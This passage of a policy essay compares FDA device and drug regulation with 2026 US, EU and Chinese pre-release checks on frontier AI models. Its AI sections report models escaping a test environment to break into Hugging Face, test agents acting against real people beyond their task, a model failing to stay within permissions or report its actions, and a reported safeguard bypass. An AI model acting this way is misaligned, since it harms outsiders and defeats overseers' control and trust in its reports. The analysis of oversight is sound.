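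| II, moderate risk | Hearing aids | Show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale | $24 million |
| III, high risk | Pacemakers, heart valves | Provide clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness | $75 million |

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, takes these costs from a survey in which 204 mostly young companies reported their own spending, so the figures are rough.

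Only the Class III process resembles drug approval. The maker of a Class II device has to show that it is similar enough to an existing product, usually without a clinical trial. Moving a type of device from Class III to Class II therefore removes most of the burden of proving that each new product works. This is the closest thing in device regulation to repealing the 1962 efficacy requirement for drugs. Moving a type of device from Class II to Class I usually ends review before sale.

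### How a device type changes class

The FDA can move a type of device to a lower class once experience has made its risks clearer, but this can take a long time. The agency announced in 1994 that it would move daily-wear soft contact lenses to Class II, about ten years after it first considered doing so. Much of the evidence it needed was in companies' confidential applications. Lenses for overnight wear stayed in Class III.

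Companies can also petition for a change, but Rogers left those cases out of the main analysis. Patent filings for the petitioned types jumped in the year of the announcement, and their long-run increase was more than twice as large as for types the FDA moved on its own. Companies may petition when they already have promising products, so including these cases would have exaggerated the effect of the rule change.

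That left 12 types that moved from Class III to Class II, including contact lenses, spinal fusion implants, digital mammography machines and devices that break up kidney stones with shock waves. Another 121 types, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing, moved from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998. For the 1996 changes, the FDA scored devices partly on the number of reported deaths and injuries. In 1998 it also required that a type have no recent reported deaths.

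Rogers compared these devices with three other groups:

- types with similar numbers of patents, new products or injuries beforehand, which Rogers prefers as a comparison
- types that treat similar conditions and carry similar risks, such as overnight contact lenses
- types that the FDA moved in the same way years later.

The estimated effect is the change for the reclassified devices minus the change for the comparison devices. For example, if patents on a reclassified type rise from 8 a year to 25, while patents on comparison types rise from 8 to 13, the estimated effect is 12 extra patents a year.

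### More products and more companies

The table gives Rogers's estimates for an average device type, using the preferred comparison group:

| Per year | Class III to II: before | Class III to II: effect | Class II to I: before | Class II to I: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 |
| New firms filing patents | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | No data | No data |
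| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.9 | 0.21 | −0.4 |

Moving device types from Class III to Class II roughly quadrupled the number of new devices and more than doubled the number of patents. The later patents also received two to three times as many citations. For a given device type, a company new to the FDA submitted a device about once every 14 years before the change and about once every two years after it.

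Device submissions rose immediately, partly because companies could now bring in products already on sale in Europe or revive ones they had shelved because of the cost of approval. American patients got these products sooner, but the rule change did not cause anyone to invent them. Patents rose more slowly over several years, as one would expect if companies had started new research.

Companies with the least experience of FDA review increased their submissions by about 850 percent, while the most experienced increased theirs by 50 percent. This fits Thomas's finding that drug regulation hurt small companies' research productivity the most. Rogers also checked whether the new companies were subsidiaries that large companies had set up to avoid lawsuits. In a sample of 20 new makers of spinal implants, only one was a subsidiary.

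The effect of moving from Class II to Class I is less certain. The increase of 10.4 patents could be due to chance, and its size depends on which patents Rogers counts. The increase almost disappeared when Rogers counted only health patents and excluded drugs, but patenting more than doubled when the count was based on patents that a language model identified as describing medical devices. The evidence that more new firms filed patents is somewhat stronger, though it also weakens under some statistical methods.

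Prices of medical procedures that used the Class I devices fell by about 27 percent relative to other procedures. (Rogers reports this as 32 percent, which is a difference in logarithms.) The estimated fall was about 13 percent when medical coders, instead of a language model, matched devices to procedures. The main estimate covers only 15 device types, ten of them used in blood tests, and uses only two years of prices from before the change. Competition may have reduced the price of simple products, but these results give little reason to expect the same for complex implants. Prices did not clearly change for devices that moved from Class III to Class II, but only three of those types had usable price data.

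### Injuries after the rules changed

After devices moved from Class III to Class II, reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year whichever comparison group was used, and the increase is statistically significant with the preferred one. The estimate for deaths also rose, though less clearly. Rogers concludes that serious injuries and deaths did not increase consistently, which is a generous reading of these results.

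More patients were probably using these devices, so the rise in injuries doesn't necessarily mean that each device was more dangerous. Rogers had too few insurance records to adjust for use, but still counts about one extra death a year for each device type in a rough cost-benefit calculation. Subtracting the $10.8 million cost of that death from $32 million in benefits from innovation leaves a net gain of about $21 million a year. Rogers's headline gain of $53 million applies only to the move from Class II to Class I. Both figures assume that the FDA's review provides no useful information about whether devices work, which leaves out one of the main arguments for requiring review.

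Rogers reports that devices became much safer after moving from Class II to Class I, with hospitalisations 61 to 71 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. But these device types had averaged only 0.14 reported hospitalisations a year, so the number could not have fallen by the estimated 1.8. Nearly all of the difference must come from an increase in reports about the comparison devices.

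That makes the result sensitive to how people reported injuries. The FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, the year of the first changes, and Rogers acknowledges that this probably contributed to the large relative decline. However, reports from other sources, which did not expand in the same way, also improved. Recalls fell by about half relative to the comparison group, starting around seven years after the change. The recall records begin only in 2000, so Rogers could not check whether the two groups had similar recall rates beforehand.

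### Lawsuits as a substitute for approval

Rogers attributes the improvement to legal liability. In the early 1990s, a company that was sued over a Class II device could often argue that FDA clearance protected it from claims under state law. When the FDA moved the device to Class I, the company lost that defence and had more reason to prevent injuries.

This incentive depends on how much a company has to lose. Suppose a $1 million improvement would remove a 5 percent chance of a $100 million court award. A company with $500 million in assets would reduce its expected losses by $5 million, so it should make the improvement. A company with only $5 million in assets would go bankrupt before paying most of the award, so the improvement would reduce its expected losses by only $250,000, and it may decide against it.

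Rogers found the pattern this theory predicts. Among publicly traded companies, the largest third became much more likely to file patents mentioning safety, and reported injuries from smaller companies' devices fell less. Rogers suggests requiring small companies to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check those companies' products.

In 2015, the FDA moved more than 200 device types from Class II to Class I. Most of them already had no special protection from lawsuits, so the move did not take any away. The number of new companies filing patents nearly doubled within two years, while injuries and recalls did not change noticeably. Rogers takes this as evidence that liability caused the earlier improvement.

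But we would see the same result if the earlier improvement came from the change in reporting, because the database didn't change in a similar way in 2015. The timing of the court decisions also fits the theory poorly. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court weakened the legal defence for Class II devices generally. The FDA moved 56 of Rogers's 121 device types after that year, when their makers had already lost much of their protection.

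*FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues instead that innovation itself makes devices safer. Under Class II rules, companies may avoid the latest technology because it could make their product too different from those already on sale. This argument is plausible for individual products, but it does not easily explain why safety stayed the same after 2015 despite the large increase in new companies.

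Whichever explanation is right, the 2015 result suggests that the FDA could stop reviewing many low-risk devices before sale without a noticeable increase in injuries. It is weaker evidence that lawsuits can replace approval.

### Why it matters that the FDA chose the devices

The FDA moved these devices because it expected lighter rules to be safe for them. If injuries did not increase, that may only show that the agency chose well, and loosening the rules for other devices could still have increased injuries. Rogers accepts this limit and says the results apply to lower-risk devices within each class.

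The FDA's choice of which devices to reclassify could also bias the estimates for innovation. By the time the FDA understands a device well enough to reclassify it, engineers may also know enough to improve it, so some of the later inventions might have appeared under the old rules. Rogers found no sign of this in the decade before the changes, when the reclassified and comparison devices followed similar trends. The sudden rise in submissions also suggests that the rule change was the cause, since technical knowledge usually builds up gradually.

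Comparing devices that the FDA moved to lighter rules early with those it moved later helps, because the agency eventually judged both groups suitable for those rules. But it may have delayed moving the second group because those devices were riskier or less well understood. Matching devices on past injuries can also miss differences in risk, because most types had very few reported injuries, and two devices with none on record can still differ in how dangerous they are.

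Rogers's most convincing finding is the large increase in new products after devices left Class III. It appears with all three comparison groups and several statistical methods, even though there were only 12 device types. The safety results are much less certain.

### The cost of going first

A company can lose time because the FDA demands a lot of evidence, or because the company does not know what evidence the FDA will demand. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, tried to measure the effect of this uncertainty using 847 high-risk devices and 693 drugs that companies submitted between 1977 and 2007.

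The first device of a new type spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in FDA review than the second. Stern estimates in the published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), that this delay adds at least 7 percent to the total cost of bringing the device to market.

Drugs showed the opposite pattern. Each later drug in a given group took about 2 percent longer to review, so the tenth waited nearly 20 percent longer than the first. The FDA has good reason to hurry the first treatment of its kind. It can do so more easily for drugs because applications have well-defined contents and companies usually run the same three phases of trials, whereas devices range from breast implants to pacemakers and the FDA's rules allow many kinds of study.

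Stern also tested whether reviewers take longer over the first device because the technology is unfamiliar. The test used heart devices, including implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms with electric shocks. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator in 1984, and from 1997 it put some newer designs, such as one with two electrodes, into new categories. The first device in a new category still faced a delay, even though reviewers already knew how defibrillators worked. Once Stern accounted for the new category, the novelty of the technology did not help explain review times.

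The FDA sometimes publishes guidance on how it will judge a type of device. For drug-eluting stents, small tubes that hold an artery open and release medicine, it published guidance in 2008, six years after the first application. By then it had received five applications and approved four. Across nine types of device, approval times fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months, after the FDA published guidance.

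Reviewers had also gained experience by then, so approvals might have become faster anyway. Stern did not measure whether the guidance reduced the evidence companies had to provide. Together with the defibrillator result, this is still fairly good evidence that unclear standards cause delay even when the technology is familiar.

This cost is separate from the cost of strict standards. Suppose the FDA wants a trial with 300 patients. If it announces this in advance, the company runs one trial. If it doesn't, the company may submit a trial with 100 patients and then learn that it needs another with 300. The standard is equally strict in both cases, but in the second the company pays to test 400 patients and loses the time it spent on the first trial. Publishing the standard would avoid the first trial without letting a weaker product through. The distinction also matters for AI models, whose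 standard for release is still unclear.

Stern describes a real case like this. In 2002 Acorn Cardiovascular thought it was close to approval for a device that helps shrink enlarged hearts, but the FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took another three years and cost $30 million. Stern's figure of 7.2 months covers only the time after a company applies, so it leaves out much of this kind of delay. Rising and Moscovitch (2015), in *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices*, found that the main trials of 27 innovative devices lasted a median of three years. Repeating even one trial of that length would take far longer than the extra review.

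Later entrants can benefit from what the FDA learned from the pioneer without paying for it. Stern found that companies with little money were 25 to 52 percent less common among pioneers in heart devices than among followers. FDA advisers with financial ties to device companies were 18 percent more likely to vote for a new device, mainly because they supported competitors' products. They may have done so because approving a competitor's device would make it easier for their own companies to follow.

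Guidance cannot fully solve the pioneer's problem, because the FDA may need to see several products before it knows what to ask for. If it writes detailed rules too early, it may require the wrong tests. Before a pioneer starts an expensive trial, the FDA could still say what evidence it expects, and then revise those expectations for later products.

### New and high-risk devices

Rogers's study doesn't include products like Stern's pioneers. All of Rogers's devices belonged to established types, and none was needed to keep a patient alive. Companies had also spent years testing many of them under the stricter rules. The FDA could relax its requirements for contact lenses partly because earlier applications had shown what could go wrong, evidence that doesn't yet exist for a new device.

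Rogers's results suggest that experience with a device type matters. Safety was more likely to worsen when the FDA moved a type to a lower class early, and the estimated harm disappeared only for types that had existed for about 30 years before leaving Class III, or 63 years before leaving Class II. These thresholds are uncertain, since the first comes from just 25 device types, but they make it hard to use the study to argue for lighter rules on new technology. In a brief on the 2023 version of the research, Rogers had suggested that benefits might reach $55 billion a year if they extended to 2,500 current Class II types, but only about a quarter of Class II types meet the 63-year threshold.

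Other research suggests that testing is more valuable for newer and riskier devices. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the United States with the European Union, which had less demanding rules. They found signs that the stricter American tests produced valuable information. In their model, which weighed that information against delay and higher costs, American policy was close to optimal, while Europe would have gained from more testing. They also found that collecting more evidence after devices go on sale could help in both places.

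Europe has since tightened its rules, but the effect on innovation is still hard to measure. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, until 2026 the claim that the resulting delays reduce innovation rested largely on companies' own reports. A new economic model suggests that three more years of patent protection for Europe's highest-risk devices would increase development effort by about 13 percent. The model supports the idea that long assessments discourage research by using up patent time, as they do for drugs, but it does not show that weaker evidence would be good enough for these devices.

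Mistakes with a new device can also be hard to correct. Dhruva, Darrow and colleagues warn in *Ensuring Patient Safety and Benefit in Use of Medical Devices* that more flexible approval leaves more uncertainty about benefits and risks, and that regulators can find it hard to act once a device is on sale. Lawsuits may not make up for this. The inexperienced companies that responded most strongly to lighter rules in Rogers's study often have few assets, and a company that cannot pay for the injuries it causes has less reason to fear being sued.

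## Pre-release checks on frontier AI models in 2026

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, resemble Stern's pioneering devices more than contact lenses, because nobody has decades of injury reports on them and developers can't be sure what evidence would satisfy a regulator. American law doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model. In June 2026, however, the government forced one company to withdraw two models and asked another to delay a launch. Some policy researchers now think the country has a licensing system, even though no law established one.

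### Proposals for an FDA for AI

In May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a Senate subcommittee that AI systems should go through a safety review like the FDA's review of drugs before wide release. He had in mind products that would reach something like 100 million people. A government agency would review them, monitor them after release, and have the power to recall them. He didn't specify what evidence a developer would have to provide.

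The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, went further later that year in *Safe Before Sale*. It proposed approval gates for foundation models, which are general models that companies adapt to many tasks. Developers would have to convince a regulator that a model was safe, and outside evaluators would check their evidence. The AI Now Institute, an American group often critical of the industry, was more cautious in its 2024 memo *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, which did not propose a particular agency or standard of proof. The memo stressed that much of the FDA's influence comes from its power to keep a product off the market, and it discussed proof that a system works as well as proof that it is safe.

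*Certified Safe* (2024) contains a much more detailed plan, based mainly on how American regulators certify aircraft. It would cover any model that a company planned to train with more than a set amount of computation. The company would need a regulator's authorisation before training, and would submit a timetable, its security measures and a forecast of the model's abilities. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements and the company would design an experiment to test each one. If the finished model met them all, the regulator would issue a certificate with conditions on deployment.

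This goes further than drug law, since a chemist doesn't need the FDA's permission to make a new compound. The plan starts this early because someone could steal a dangerous model, or its developer could use it internally, before release. But it depends on a complete list of requirements and reliable experiments, and *Certified Safe* acknowledges that both are hard to produce. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell warned the same year that even defining the product to be approved would be difficult.

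On a podcast on 6 October 2026, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style approval system for AI (Shibu, 2026, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). According to the Chinese news site iFeng (2026), Hinton pointed out that a drug company has to spend about a billion dollars convincing the FDA, and argued that AI should face at least that kind of requirement. Under the proposal, as the Chinese outlet Huxiu (2026) describes it, developers would have to prove that frontier products are safe, with an independent assessment, before releasing them. He guessed that only a year or two remained before the situation became much worse.

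Marcus, *Certified Safe* and Hinton all ask for proof of safety, not efficacy, so their proposals are closer to the 1938 drug law than to the 1962 amendments. But safety and efficacy may be hard to separate in practice. As the FDA found with insulin, a regulator can't decide whether a risk is acceptable without considering the product's benefits.

### Models that companies held back

The first models kept from the public in 2026 were held back by their own developers. In April Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview for general use because it was so good at hacking. Instead, the company gave it to selected organisations so they could use it to secure their software.

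Holding back a model that can break into computers gives potential victims time to fix their systems. Delaying a drug mostly lacks this benefit, because it gives researchers time to learn about the drug but doesn't make patients any better at tolerating the side effects. Anthropic therefore had good reason to be cautious, though outsiders can't tell how much harm the delay prevented.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of the model's behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had improved at long, difficult tasks but still had trouble staying within its permissions and reporting what it had done, according to iFeng. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

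Drug companies also abandon most of their candidates before applying for approval. But a company that drops a weak drug knows the FDA would probably have refused it, whereas OpenAI gave up sales that no regulator had forbidden. OpenAI also wrote the standard and judged the result itself, so it could have released the model anyway.

### Thirty days of voluntary access

The government was already testing some models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the blog post *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026).

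Mythos Preview prompted the government to do more. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directs several departments to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

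The order also directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to it for up to 30 days
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to those partners, not immediately before the public launch, so the public may have to wait longer.

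The order sets no test that a model must pass, and it expressly does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On paper this is much weaker than the 1938 drug law, which let officials refuse a drug. Under the order, a developer can release a model even if officials object, or without showing it to them.

Just Security, a legal journal, explains that the president could not have ordered companies to get a permit without an existing or new statute, and that the order did not invoke one. Ten days later the Commerce Department found a statute it could use.

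### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, for general use on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a letter from the US government directing it to cut off access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. The letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, according to the company's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*.

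The department had used export-control law, which restricts only what foreigners can obtain. But Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of all its users. Anthropic therefore had to switch the models off for everyone, including Americans.

In its July account of the dispute, the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, said that another company had reported a way around Fable's safeguards and that the public learned of this only from the press. Anthropic maintained that it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. The government relied on verbal evidence and produced no expert report. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and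 that the law did not require them to.

The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to a new evaluation of "diversion risks". DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security problems. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the controls if "circumstances change" or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the letter did not set criteria for bringing them back, and that the agreement did not specify what other developers would have to do.

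Nineteen days is short compared with the year or so that the FDA takes to review an ordinary drug. The 1962 amendments also let the health secretary suspend a drug immediately if it is an imminent hazard to the public, but the secretary must then offer the company a prompt hearing. Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private. People outside those talks don't know the danger, so they can't judge whether withdrawing Fable prevented serious harm or was a type II error.

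### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone, but on 26 June it released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and attributed it to a government request. On 8 July officials gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

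OpenAI did not think that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). *Certified Safe* lists Altman among the public supporters of approval regulation, so OpenAI was presumably objecting to this particular process rather than to any review.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that one of the GPT-5.6 models and an unreleased prototype had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Spencer Fane, they reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. A check before public release can't prevent an accident during a developer's own tests, and the executive order contains no rules for how developers run those tests. The 1962 amendments dealt with a similar gap by regulating the testing of drugs in people as well as their sale. *Certified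 Safe* would address the gap in AI by requiring authorisation before training.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

Officials finished the voluntary framework at the end of July. Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued for it on 1 September, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The government released 132 pages of records that month, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

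On 30 October the government refused to release the framework itself, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as an agreement in September. It withheld 30 records in full, but had to list them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list:

- The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July.
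- The record cited for the government's legal authority is a draft of the executive order from May. This is a surprising place to find authority over releases, since the final order disclaims any licensing power.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI developers, dated from 25 June to 17 September. They identify the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is plausible for the hacking benchmark, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. It seems less plausible for disclosing a deadline or a right of appeal. The FDA keeps companies' trade secrets confidential but publishes the standard their drugs have to meet.

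### Whether this is licensing

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders still don't know which models it covers, who can read the framework, or whether developers may share models with other governments. Conner's main argument, already made in the Center for American Progress article, is that no single step amounts to licensing, but after the government removed Anthropic's models, other developers had reason to treat any request as an order. The Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026), even though it usually favours lighter regulation.

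In a licensing system, a product stays off the market until an official permits it. GPT-5.6 was in that position for the 12 days between its limited and full launches. Fable was already on sale, so the government's action was more like a forced recall. Cato presents the Fable case as punishment for refusing a voluntary test, but that isn't clear, because Anthropic says it had cooperated with government testers. The case suggests instead that cooperating doesn't guarantee a developer can keep its model on sale.

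The withheld messages show that officials were still approving early users in mid-September, so their involvement went well beyond the June emergencies. But approving early users is different from deciding whether a model can be released at all. The public record does not show what would happen if a developer released a covered model over the government's objections. It is fair to say the government can delay a release when it wants to, but not that every frontier model now needs its permission.

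The table compares drug approval with the two ways in which the government has intervened in AI releases:

| | New drug | Voluntary AI framework | June export order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal statute | Executive order | Export-control law |
| Who tests | The company; the FDA reviews the results | Government measures hacking ability; other testing undisclosed | No expert report published |
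| Published standard | "Substantial evidence", with detailed guidance | None; benchmark and framework are secret | None |
| Burden of proof | On the company | Not stated in the order | In effect on Anthropic, to get the controls lifted |
| Deadline | 180 days in law; longer review goals in practice | Up to 30 days of access | None |
| Reasons given | FDA tells the company what is lacking | None published | No specifics in the letter |
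| Appeal | Hearing, then the courts | None created by the order | Private negotiation |
| Duties after release | Report side effects; FDA can withdraw approval | Undisclosed | Commitments agreed with Commerce |

### Europe and China

In the European Union, a developer doesn't need approval to release a general-purpose model, but the AI Act requires it to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations could pose systemic risks. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Commission relied on the existing cybersecurity duties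 and supported a staged release, according to the newsletter techieray. The system depends more on continuing duties than on a decision before launch. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, meaning products built around a model. It may therefore be unclear whether a developer has to report an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing.

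China's rules are closer to an approval system. Under measures in force since 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details with the internet regulator. The national standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it is not supposed to answer. Chinese companies therefore know much more about the test they face than American developers do. However, much of the test concerns political content, and the rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market group, argues that registration has turned into licensing and gives the government a veto over what AI products can tell people. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 also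 added AI governance duties.

### What critics and supporters want instead

Cato dislikes FDA-style approval, which it expects to lead to political favouritism and control by the regulated companies. But it considers the White House process worse in some ways, because the FDA must follow an established procedure and decide on technical grounds. This slightly overstates how much the FDA is constrained, since Seidman found that one official blocked new heart drugs for years under the same published legal standard that applied to everyone else. Still, Wardell could compare American and British pharmacies and show which drugs were missing, and the FDA later changed its practice. Outsiders can't challenge an AI decision in this way if they don't know the standard or which models the government has delayed.

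People who want stronger oversight make a similar complaint. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) says the executive order created the beginnings of a workable system but should have made it mandatory. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the export order the "worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that month that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein points out that Amodei had also asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which a "standardless export letter" did not provide.

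Cato and the left-leaning Center for American Progress both want Congress to replace the current process with a statute. Conner's version would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but the government would have to disclose the decision and defend it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. Conner sees two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at such a system. Cato wants a law that covers only significant risks and otherwise leaves developers as free as possible. A published standard would answer much of the criticism from both sides, but they would still disagree about how many models it should cover and how strict it should be.

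## Can tests of an AI model do what clinical trials do?

Anyone drafting a published standard for frontier models must decide what developers have to prove. The 1962 amendments required proof that a drug works as its maker claims. Marcus, Hinton and *Certified Safe* would instead require proof that a model is safe. That is much harder to prove with a test, because it covers everything anyone might do with the model, whereas a trial of a blood pressure drug can look for one effect.

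Drug regulators can weigh side effects against a proven benefit, so they never ask for proof of complete safety. Most proposals for regulating AI would not require proof of benefit, so the regulator would have nothing to weigh the risk against.

### What an efficacy test would look like

An AI product with one purpose is fairly easy to test for efficacy. If a company claims that its software helps radiologists find lung cancer, researchers could randomly assign patients to radiologists who use the software or to radiologists who don't, then count the cancers each group missed. Researchers can also run randomised trials of products that hold conversations. The consultancy Innolitics reports that Limbic, which makes AI therapy agents, published a randomised, double-blind evaluation of them in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026.

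A general model has no single claimed effect. A regulator could still test particular claims, such as that a model helps programmers finish their work sooner, but requiring proof would add little where users can judge for themselves, as programmers can by running the code. Proof would add more for software that looks for tumours, because a patient can't tell when it has missed one.

An efficacy test could be more useful for a model's safeguards. A developer might claim that its filter blocks 99 percent of requests for help with biological weapons, even from people who have spent a week trying to get round it. Outside testers can check that claim because the developer has specified the effect and the conditions. They would learn nothing from the result about harms the filter was not meant to stop.

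### A product that keeps changing

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) set out the conditions that make approval regulation workable for drugs. They doubted that frontier AI met those conditions yet, but thought better testing methods and experience with lighter rules could change this.

One condition is that the regulator can identify the product. Every tablet of a drug contains the same compound, so the FDA can combine results from thousands of patients, and the law defines which compounds count as new. But a developer or customer can change an AI model after a regulator has tested it, by retraining it on new examples or connecting it to software that lets it carry out tasks by itself. Either change may alter the model's risks, so test results for one version may be a poor guide to the next.

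An AI model's purpose is also hard to define. A drug's label lists its approved uses. Doctors also prescribe drugs off-label, but a drug still has few plausible uses compared with a model that will respond to almost any request. Slides from the FDA list defining a product's intended use among the main challenges of generative AI in medicine.

A regulator could approve one fixed version of a model, together with the software around it, and require new tests after any major change, though someone would have to decide which changes are major. For medical devices, the FDA can approve a company's plan for expected changes in advance, so the company doesn't have to file a new application for each one. A similar plan would work for a developer's own regular updates, but not for the changes other people make to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

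### Known developers, unknown users

Regulators also know who makes drugs. Development is expensive, patents identify the owner, and one company submits the application and answers for it. Frontier models also have few, well-known developers, largely because training costs so much. But many other companies build products on these models and make important decisions about safeguards, often without the expertise or information to test them properly. Doctors and pharmacists control much of what happens to a drug after approval, and AI has no comparable profession.

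Open-weight models make the problem worse. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent ones were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If an approval rule covered only frontier companies, open-weight models, which nobody can recall, would offer much the same abilities about half a year later.

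Rising training costs could keep the number of developers small enough to supervise. Cheaper training methods would have the opposite effect, and Carpenter and Ezell could not predict which effect would be stronger.

### Harms with no known odds

Toxicologists reviewing a new drug know to look for liver damage, and decades of records show how often it leads to a transplant or death. Experts can list some possible harms from AI, such as help with biological weapons, but cannot put a probability on them. There may be others that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell thought that perhaps the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI was that AI's risks are not well defined or measurable.

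Some harms that were once speculative have since happened. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing in July 2026. The following month, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their assigned task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute responded by pausing its riskiest hacking tests and restricting the agents' internet access, and it began monitoring tests as they ran. Such incidents help regulators decide what to look for, but a handful of them isn't enough to estimate how likely a harm is, least of all a catastrophe that has never occurred.

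The victims in these cases had not chosen to use the product. Most side effects of a drug fall on the patient who takes it, though thalidomide was a terrible exception. Gieringer's "informed choice", in which patients learn the risks and decide for themselves, therefore makes some sense for drugs. It does not protect a person whose computer is attacked by someone else's AI agent.

Customers also have less reason to insist on safety tests when other people will bear the harm, which strengthens the case for making the tests compulsory. Harm to people other than customers also makes the tests harder to design, because researchers who followed only a model's users, as a drug trial follows patients, would miss many of the people harmed.

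### Tests and models that regulators can't see

A drug company can hardly hide a clinical trial, because it has to file with the FDA before testing a drug in people, and hospitals and outside statisticians take part. An AI developer can run a test on its own computers and never mention the result. Other industries face far closer supervision. For example, Carpenter and Ezell cite figures showing that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

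Even drug companies become less diligent after approval. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run follow-up studies on them. Companies have more reason to cooperate before approval, since one that misleads the FDA about one drug will soon need permission for another. That incentive might work well on AI developers, who release new models several times a year, but only if a regulator could refuse to allow a release.

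A drug developed in secret is also hard to profit from, because insurers won't cover an unapproved product and pharmacies won't sell it. Unlike an abandoned compound on a shelf, an unreleased AI model can still do harm if someone steals it or its developer uses it carelessly, which is why *Certified Safe* would require authorisation before training.

A regulator may be able to enforce such a rule for the largest models, because training them takes huge data centres whose operators could report unusual activity. Such reporting would miss models that need much less computing power, and developers could move to countries without reporting rules.

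### Benchmarks, attacks and uplift studies

A good randomised trial measures the outcome that matters, in people similar to those who will take the drug, and a comparison group shows what would have happened without the drug. Tests of AI models usually lack at least one of these features.

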